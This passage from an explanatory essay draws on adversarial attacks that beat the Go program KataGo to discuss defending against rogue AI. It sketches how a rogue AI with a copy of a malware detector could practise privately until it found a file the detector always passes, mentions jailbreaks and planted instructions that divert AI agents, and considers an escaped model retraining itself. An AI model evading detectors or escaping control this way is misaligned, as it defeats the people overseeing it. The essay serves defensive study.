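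Attempts to fix this weakness had limited success. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, but in 2024 the researchers reported that a newly trained attacker beat the improved version 91 percent of the time. They then alternated between training the defender and the attacker for nine rounds, and a final attacker still won 81 percent of games. A new Go program with a different kind of neural network lost 78 percent of its games. Some of these defenses worked against the older attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained against it.

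Branwen expected competition and reinforcement learning to expose such gaps quickly, but KataGo learned by playing enormous numbers of games against versions of itself, which probably shared the same blind spot. A malware detector could have a similar gap despite excellent test results. If a rogue AI obtained a copy, it could practise in private until it found a file that the detector always passes. Defenders can keep their detectors secret, limit how often outsiders can test them and combine different kinds, but the Go results show that even programs from different developers can share a weakness.

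Broad models don't clearly avoid the problem. Breadth may help a system notice something odd, as a person can after seeing the ring trick once. But users regularly find wordings that get around the safety training of language models, and planted instructions can divert an AI agent from its task. LawZero expects Scientist AI to resist planted instructions because it would treat them as evidence about what somebody wrote, but says this needs more study.

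The attacker in these experiments was itself a narrow system, and it beat a much stronger player by exploiting one weakness, so a specialized defense might also beat a far more capable AI. To train one in the same way, defenders would need a copy of the rogue AI and a task in which they could measure success. The developer of an escaped model would usually still have the weights, but a utility under attack would not. If the rogue AI retrained itself after escaping, the developer's copy would gradually become less useful for finding the rogue AI's weaknesses.
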